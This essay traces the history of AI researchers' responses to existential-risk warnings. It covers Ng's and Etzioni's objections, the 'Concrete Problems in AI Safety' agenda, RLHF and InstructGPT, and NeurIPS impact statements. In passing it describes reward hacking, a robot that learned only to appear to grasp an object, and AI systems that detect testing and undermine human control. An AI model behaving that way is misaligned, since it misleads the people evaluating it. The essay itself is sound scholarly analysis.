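The open letter associated with the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI printed it in its magazine that winter. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Etzioni all signed, as did at least eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel. But the letter recommends only research to make AI systems reliable and useful, so that they "do what we want them to do". It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. A researcher who thought Bostrom's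 scenario absurd could consistently sign it, so the signatures are better evidence of what the profession would publicly endorse than of what it believed.

The blog essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* was more hopeful. It listed prominent researchers who had voiced concern and argued that the supposed controversy was minor. This argument had some merit, because many sceptics accepted that a few people should study the problem and many advocates asked for little more.

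### The main objections

Ng's objection is the one people remember best. He had taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and suffer terribly from pollution there, he argued, but nobody could usefully work on it yet. A year later Ng, who had already served on a committee on the subject, told a conference that he didn't object to such committees, "but I don't want to be on it", as Fortune (2016) reported.

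Ng also gave technical reasons. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he noted that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs examples that people have labelled. He added that translation programs had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any human could, but still translated worse than humans. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

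Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If a danger is *T* years away and the solution takes *S* years, work has to begin within *T* − *S* years. If the danger were 200 years off and a solution took 30, Ng could safely leave the problem to his successors. But someone who thinks the danger has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 30 years accepts at least that chance of being too late by waiting. Advocates of starting early did not need to believe that AI was close. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued for starting because the work would take several decades.

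Russell also objected to the Mars comparison because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested, as a closer comparison, a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

None of this fully answers Ng's complaint that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. In 2015 nobody knew what an advanced system would look like, so early safety researchers could easily have studied the wrong kind of machine. His timescale has held up much less well. Ng had hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but said nobody could predict when it would come. Language models provided one within about five years. Burden and colleagues describe these models as the first to approach general-purpose systems, and their successors are far more capable. They are not yet superintelligent,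 but it is now hard to justify waiting on the assumption that superintelligence is "hundreds of years" away.

A second objection was that the warnings rested on philosophy rather than experiments. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, later told an audience that philosophers, social scientists and writers shared the worry, but that among AI scientists it was "very much a fringe argument". *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, which quotes him, adds that machine learning researchers see themselves as scientists and tend to scoff when philosophers call their work dangerous. An author's profession is a poor reason to reject an argument, but the early literature did contain very few experiments.

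Defenders of the warnings replied with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it gives less support to reasoning without experiments, because Szilard proposed a specific mechanism that physicists could test. After 2014, safety researchers moved towards testable work, notably with the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This weakened the complaint that the subject had nothing to measure, though researchers still could not test the last step of the argument, permanent loss of control.

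Researchers also remembered that funding had collapsed after the inflated promises of earlier decades. A professor who talked about superhuman machines risked raising hopes that would lead to another collapse. If people believed the warnings, governments could also restrict research. Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with development limited to a small set of government-approved researchers. These concerns gave researchers reasons to dislike the warning, but they have no bearing on whether it is true. The record of failed predictions is relevant to its truth and justified a low starting estimate, though it became weaker evidence with each year after 2012 that progress continued.

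Finally, Ng thought that attention should go to present harms. He believed that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary danger, and that the real danger was losing jobs to automation. In 2017 he went further and said that people were using the hype to whitewash the problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Russell usually replied that naming a risk doesn't make someone an enemy of AI, any more than nuclear safety engineers are against electricity. That answers a different accusation, which Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg had made, that people worried about AI ignored its benefits. On resources, the evidence supports the advocates. McAleese counted only about 400 full-time safety workers even in 2022, too few to have drawn much effort away from other work. Attention from the press and ministers is scarcer and harder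 to measure. Later progress in AI did not weaken Ng's concern about jobs, since more capable systems make both job losses and existential risk more pressing.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought with an anonymous one-question survey, which AAAI sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentage for each answer, from which the number of people can be calculated.

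| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was too far off to foresee.

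Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had no question about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They noted that the same figures could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Bostrom suspected that the expert surveys he cited put too little weight on late dates.

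Another flaw in the wording was that a fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would sensibly have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was still more likely. Also, 113 of the 193 fellows did not reply. Depending on their opinions, the share of all fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years could have been anywhere from 3 to 62 per cent. The extremes are implausible, but Dafoe and Russell's preferred evidence had a similar weakness, since fewer than a third of the people approached across Bostrom's survey groups responded.

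Etzioni did establish that very few of the senior researchers who replied thought superintelligence was near. That would have been a good answer to anyone claiming it was imminent, but Bostrom had explicitly not claimed this. In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still held that scientists should judge the risk from data, and said the remaining questions would be answered in time.

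### Objections in researchers' own words

In another survey that year, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings mattered most. Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 researchers who answered the first question thought misunderstandings played a large part. The second question received 74 written answers.

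Katja Grace, who led the work, thought that the first three categories in her list of responses expressed one view. On this view, the public sees a few impressive demonstrations and assumes that AI can do much more, when those demonstrations are a large part of what it can do. Slight changes to a task can make a program fail, and people have to specify each problem very precisely. Building a machine that could go out into the world and live successfully as a rat would be a wildly ambitious goal. This view led Grace to conclude that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. It described the AI of 2016 well, but language models that handle many tasks without separate training have since weakened this objection more than any of the others.

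Grace admitted that her question had a weakness. "People's concerns" covered both Russell's worry about incomplete objectives and newspaper stories about killer robots, so nobody can tell which a given respondent meant. She also suspected that many researchers assumed nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, and therefore that anyone who did worry must expect it soon. Etzioni reasoned the same way from his poll.

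David Krueger entered the field during the deep learning boom and later became a prominent safety advocate. In *Facing AI extinction*, he says he first assumed that researchers had good reasons for their lack of concern, but decided after ten years that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. In his account, most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks after several cycles of failed hype, and had stopped asking what would happen if the whole project succeeded. He says they dismissed outsiders who raised the question as ignorant, without knowing the arguments themselves.

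Krueger has also recalled that colleagues dismissed Russell, despite his standing, as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI" and refers to approaches older than machine learning, which had been on the rise since the 1990s. If so, the field's change of methods had led researchers to dismiss the person best qualified to warn them. Russell's argument still applied to the newer methods, because it concerned programs that optimise an objective, as neural networks do. By about 2016, Krueger recalls, open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When he told a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would call that cool and go on to describe some work on computer vision.

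This account is one participant's memory of the people he happened to meet, written years later, and he had taken a side in the dispute. People can also be politely indifferent because they have considered the problem and judged it remote. Krueger thought none of the published criticisms of Bostrom's book were very good, but Davis at least had read it closely and could name the steps in its argument that he rejected.

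## How safety problems were restated as machine learning research

Andrew Ng had complained that he didn't know how to work productively on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a partial answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems that researchers could study with the systems they already had, without accepting or even discussing the argument about extinction. The approach succeeded on those terms, though much of the original argument was lost along the way. A method that two of the six helped develop in 2017 was later used to turn language models into commercial chatbots.

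### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The rule that assigns the reward is called the objective. Accidents can happen because the designers write the wrong objective or because the right one is impractical to check. They can also happen while the robot is learning, even if the objective is right.

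| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Asking people about every decision costs too much | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
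| Safe exploration | Learning requires trying unfamiliar actions | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Working conditions differ from training conditions | Clean a factory floor by methods that are only safe in an office |

It is hard to stop a robot from causing side effects. A designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that the robot shouldn't break. A general penalty for changing the office avoids the need for a list, but it also gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing the office. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

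Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. On that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not press it. A robot penalised this way might also smash the vase immediately, since it would then lose the option of smashing it later.

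The five problems can arise without superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They assigned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to a "futurist community" whose work had little to do with modern machine learning. The two communities were not entirely separate, since a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme partly supported Paul Christiano, one of the six co-authors. In an interview that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei called his disagreement with people like Nick Bostrom tactical. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what the five problems would look like in a system more powerful than humans, but he wanted to study versions he could test.

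The paper was warmly received, at least by Amodei's account. Google Research, in *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016), contrasted it with earlier discussion that it called "very hypothetical and speculative". Gizmodo joked that the researchers had "for some strange reason" preferred a cleaning robot to a superintelligence that wants to enslave people. Oren Etzioni, a sceptic, also praised the paper, telling a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei believed that sceptics like Etzioni had objected mainly to the vagueness of the subject. But Etzioni's article on the AAAI poll that September showed that he had welcomed the research without changing his mind about the larger danger.

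Researchers then built a shared test, as is usual in machine learning when a new problem appears. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the five problems into small simulated environments and tested two standard learning programs in them. Both programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed where it omitted something the designers wanted. This was unsurprising, as neither had any mechanism for dealing with the omission. The researchers hoped that future versions would serve as a benchmark for safety.

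### Learning from human comparisons

Side effects and reward hacking both begin when a designer writes down the wrong objective. One response is to have the program infer the objective from people's judgements instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for complicated tasks. The team came mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) connected the project with DeepMind's technical safety team. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Stuart Russell to explain why the problem mattered, but readers could check the results, such as whether a simulated robot did a backflip, without considering either writer's arguments.

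In this method, a program called the policy controls a robot or plays a video game, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip and predicts that people will prefer the clip with the higher total. The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. People compare clips of its new behaviour, and the process repeats.

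If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the gap between the clips' totals, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that each answer was random. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although choosing clips this way made results worse on some tasks.

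Researchers had tried learning from human ratings before, on much simpler problems. Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on anything as expensive as human judgement. But the experiments needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and tasks with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to backflip took about 900 judgements, made in less than an hour while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. Christiano and colleagues published their paper in the NeurIPS proceedings, where it reached the audience that Bostrom's book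 had mostly failed to persuade.

OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. People had rewarded whatever looked like grasping, so training produced that behavior without the robot planning to deceive anyone. The fix depended on somebody noticing the problem, which becomes harder when people have to judge work they don't fully understand.

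### From backflips to chatbots

Language models learn to predict text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of further story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human preferences to train GPT-3 to do what users ask.

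About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. The researchers then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, as the simulated robot had been trained. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting system, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41 to 21 per cent, but tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

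For the largest model, the final runs of this extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. A company could find that persuasive without having any opinion about extinction. Later the same year, OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods and slightly different data, including conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides.

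The systems also learned their judges' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged even when a question had a clear answer. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Both are mild cases of the problem with the grasping robot, because the training rewarded what the judges liked, which only approximately matched what people wanted.

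By 2026 learning from preferences was an ordinary topic in reinforcement learning. *PAWS* (2026) tries to reduce a mismatch between the data used to learn people's preferences and the behaviour that the policy later produces. *SP3O* (2026) drops the reward model and estimates directly from comparisons how much better one segment of behaviour is than another. Both still start from pairs of short segments, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and a researcher can improve on either without thinking about superintelligence.

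### What the restatement left out

Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Their list of earlier agendas includes *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), so researchers could evidently write an agenda about superintelligence and devote little of it to the possibility of human extinction.

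Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons why researchers seldom discussed existential safety directly. It is a difficult goal for any single researcher because it involves so many people, present and future. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their own work. Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, so authors used those problems to explain it concretely. Finally, science fiction had covered the subject first, which put some academics off. The third reason fits "Concrete Problems" best, and Critch and Krueger cited the paper when they gave it. They considered the overlap with smaller problems an advantage because it allowed people with different worries to work together, but they also warned that a technique that works on present systems and fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

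Most of the examples involve failures that people can correct. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, its owner can switch it off, buy another vase and retrain it. The argument for existential risk concerns a system that prevents its owner from switching it off or retraining it. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown only in passing, while discussing side effects. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They defended their approach on the grounds that experiments on real products quickly show what works, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use human feedback as a component. This defence is reasonable, since nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, but it leaves open whether lessons from correctable failures apply to a failure that nobody can correct.

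The robot example also has one machine and, in effect, one owner. Of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, 17 involve several people, several AI systems or both. Critch and Krueger were concerned about problems that a perfectly obedient robot would do little to prevent, such as developers racing each other or people becoming too dependent on machines to manage without them.

### How "alignment" came to include product training

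A chatbot that invents facts is misaligned under the usual definition of alignment, which has always covered such cases. Training it to stop is therefore alignment research, whether its developer is worried about human extinction or customer complaints. After 2022, a more helpful and less offensive chatbot became the typical example of alignment for many researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to distinguish their goal of advancing the alignment of general-purpose models from that of companies, which often train models on human data to suit a particular product. But a reviewer sees the method and the results, and the purpose is easy to lose once other people adopt the method. Ouyang and colleagues also said openly that InstructGPT followed the wishes of its contractors and of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers in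 the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano worried in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* that if companies presented extremely cautious chatbots as the main achievement of alignment, people who found those chatbots irritating might turn against the whole effort. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 to 20 per cent and did not want a quarrel over company policy to get in the way of reducing it. One reader replied that "alignment" already seemed to mean making AI express the correct politics. Stephen Casper shared the concern about a backlash but, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, rejected the idea that existential safety work has nothing to do with current applications. A more sceptical essay, The Gradient's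 *The Artificiality of Alignment*, accepts that employees of AI companies are sincere but argues that the need for revenue still shapes the companies' technical decisions.

The wider meaning of "alignment" makes uptake hard to measure. A growing number of alignment papers could mean that more researchers fear losing control of AI, or that more of them have jobs improving chatbots. Papers written for either reason may have the same titles and methods.

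### Whether safety research sped up AI

Some members of the safety community think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" because a small model could now match one about a hundred times larger. That gain is bad news for anyone who thinks powerful AI is arriving before people know how to control it. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the safety company Conjecture made the general case against research that advances capabilities, and rejected the excuse that an advance does little damage if somebody else would soon have made it.

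Conjecture was answering *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in which Christiano defended his work. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to companies' profits because imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He expected safety researchers to contribute little to overall progress because they were few and weren't trying to accelerate it. He also thought researchers needed to put basic methods into practice before they could study how those methods fail.

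In the comments, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Defenders replied that people were mainly responding to a free and convenient chat window. The two sides disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the underlying model, and OpenAI's releases could not settle this because successive versions may have differed in their data as well as their training method. Their numerical estimates were closer than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. A defender then estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought that the extra $10 billion would speed up its arrival perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary AI investment.

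These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer. Ouyang and colleagues' results count against the claim that the method was commercially minor, since their evaluators preferred a model with the extra training to one a hundred times larger without it, although that training included imitation as well as RLHF. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team did less harm by developing it early, but also less good. He could still be right that the good outweighed the harm. The strategy of "Concrete Problems" makes this difficulty hard to avoid, because companies can usually sell a safety method that measurably improves present systems.

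### Safety in the published literature

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives the broadest account of what the field now publishes as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

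The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples, followed by a lack of ways to monitor AI systems. The rarest of the eight categories was "undesirable behaviour", which is also the closest to the existential argument because it includes work on whether a system will accept correction and what happens if it can modify its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research extends an old engineering tradition of making technologies such as aircraft and medicines safe. They argued that equating it with existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the catastrophic predictions.

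Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence supports the claim that the field is broad, but the design of their search somewhat exaggerates that breadth. "Robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning, and the databases omit most preprints, company reports and online forums, where the safety community does much of its writing, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. A topic's rarity in journals also doesn't show that it is unimportant. Existential concerns would rarely appear there if authors had described them in terms of smaller problems, as Critch and Krueger said they had.

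The number of papers per year rose from 2016 onwards, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search ended on 1 November 2023, so it cannot give safety's share of publications in 2025 or 2026. Any such figure would also depend on how safety is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only 14 per cent of the papers they found, so a simple keyword count could make safety look seven times as large as a careful reading would. The 383 papers they kept equal about 2 per cent of the 19,800 that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted in 2026. That year's NeurIPS workshops on AI agents show that the conferences accept safety as a subject, but not what fraction of the main programme it occupies.

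There is better evidence of agreement about what safety researchers should study. In May 2026 Singapore held its second international meeting on the subject, which led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. It had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. The list covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a separate area on helping society withstand failures and misuse.

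The Singapore list is more explicit about the danger than the 2015 open letter was. It lists loss of human control alongside cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and chatbots' effects on mental health, partly because the evidence had changed. The contributors describe AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them as a practical obstacle to safety testing, and they regard behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of something worse. The agenda is weak evidence of what a typical ICML author thinks, because people can endorse it while disagreeing about the probability of extinction, and those who helped write it already cared about safety. The contributors also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

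## What happened when NeurIPS required statements on harm

Conferences have considerable power over how researchers behave, because careers in machine learning depend on publishing at them. In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to write about the possible harms of their work. This left an unusually good record, since nearly 1,900 accepted papers from a single meeting contain an answer to the same question.

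### The proposal

The rule closely followed a 2018 proposal by the computer scientists Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues in *It's Time to Do Something*, which they reposted in 2021. They complained that computing researchers praised the benefits of their inventions but almost never discussed the harms, and compared this to doctors writing about a treatment without mentioning its side effects.

Their remedy was for peer reviewers to insist that each paper consider all its plausible effects on society, good and bad, and support its claims about them with citations. As a rough first threshold, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Conferences would still publish sound papers that seemed likely to do more harm than good. But universities would hold a habit of choosing harmful projects against researchers seeking jobs or promotions, much as they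 do plagiarism.

Hecht and colleagues addressed the objection that nobody can predict how people will use research. They replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they claim their work will benefit the world. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers. The papers were from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required statements on harm. Ninety-eight did not mention any potential harm, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

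However, 68 of the 100 papers did not mention any need in society either, which fits less well with the complaint about rose-tinted claims. The papers mostly promoted technical merits, with 96 promoting performance and 84 promoting efficiency. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers rather than typical ones, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field, but with 98 per cent of these papers not mentioning harm, the omission was almost certainly normal.

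### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

NeurIPS did not adopt the part of the proposal that would have enforced the rule. It told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but its call for papers warned that it might reject submissions on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) noted in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that these two messages could cause confusion. The conference also introduced ethics review, in which ordinary reviewers could flag a worrying paper for a separate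 group of ethics experts.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. The 2021 chairs replaced it with a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *AI Ethics Statements* that any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for something else.

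The checklist was still in force in 2026. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) says that authors must complete it and should consider possible harms, but do not need a section on broader impacts. ICML still has a separate impact statement. Its *2026 Call For Papers* excludes the statement from the eight-page limit and offers a ready-made sentence for authors with nothing to add. The sentence says roughly that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which the authors feel they must highlight.

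| Rule | Form of the discussion | Page limit | Option for authors with nothing to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory separate statement | Outside | Write that it does not apply |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Anywhere in the paper, plus a compulsory checklist | Inside | Give a brief answer on the checklist |
| ICML 2026 | Separate impact statement | Outside | Use the ready-made sentence |

ICML does make some specific demands, such as requiring authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the impact statement. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, need no statement because the paper itself should explain its impact.

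Ethics review has also survived at NeurIPS, but ethics reviewers can only comment on flagged papers, not reject them. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science. NeurIPS also tells ordinary reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harms. This is sensible if the aim is honesty, since researchers who expect to be punished for naming a danger will probably not name it. But it also means that authors risk very little if they barely think about the question.

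Some checklist answers are brief. *Iteration Head* (2024), a study of how language models reason step by step, answers the question about societal impact by saying that the work aims to improve understanding of machine learning systems. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for automated checking of scientific research, answers in one line that its authors see no negative impact. Either answer might be right, and two papers cannot show how common such answers are.

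### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues estimated this by counting every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and reading the 361 shorter ones individually. The figure is approximate because some of the shorter statements were hard to classify and a long statement could still be evasive. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for applications papers. Three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had told their authors that they could skip it.

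Authors tended to emphasize the positive. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude way to measure attitudes, but Nanayakkara and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read statements closely. Some statements described only benefits, and others described benefits at length before a brief caveat. One paper on reinforcement learning ended with the observation that its method, like any other of its kind, might have military uses.

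Nanayakkara and colleagues put the papers in random order and coded their statements by subject. They stopped at 300, when new statements added little. A statement could count under several subjects.

| Subject | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

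The statements mentioned efficiency most often, although NeurIPS had asked about consequences for society. Some authors connected it to lower energy use or cheaper access to technology, but others presented it as good in itself. Efficiency was also among the most common values in the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, and many researchers seem to have fallen back on this familiar value when NeurIPS asked them an unfamiliar question.

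Only about 10 per cent of the statements mentioned when an effect might occur, and these rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate effects from later ones. Nearly two thirds indicated who might be affected, though often only by naming a broad field such as healthcare.

### How researchers felt about the duty

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of the submitters spent less than two hours on their statement, and more than 75 per cent believed it did not affect the decision on their paper. Almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge a statement, yet 43 per cent were confident that theirs was adequate, perhaps because they thought nobody would check.

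Some respondents were scornful. One remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers, and a third predicted that people would soon look through earlier papers for "inspiration". Others felt unqualified, or thought their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. But some supporters said the thinking itself was the most valuable part. Of all respondents, 92 per cent wanted more examples to follow.

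The survey was small, and Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media and research mailing lists, which may have attracted people with strong feelings. The percentages for submitters are based on about 37 people. Even with a random sample of that size, a result of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The survey is better evidence that these attitudes existed than of how common they were.

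### Compliance or a new norm

The rule probably produced mostly compliance. Authors spent little time on statements that they thought nobody would assess. Some copied NeurIPS's suggested wording, that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Nanayakkara and colleagues judged that most authors wrote their statements near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS had announced the rule when much of the work was already under way. By then a statement could hardly influence the choice of project. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, computer scientists generally consider harms only once a publisher asks or a concern arises, which is too late to change course.

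Before 2020, NeurIPS did not ask authors about harm, and 98 per cent of the earlier papers did not mention it. In 2020 NeurIPS required a statement, and 90 per cent of papers included one. The case that the rule made the topic normal starts from this contrast, but the contrast mainly shows that researchers will fill in a compulsory section.

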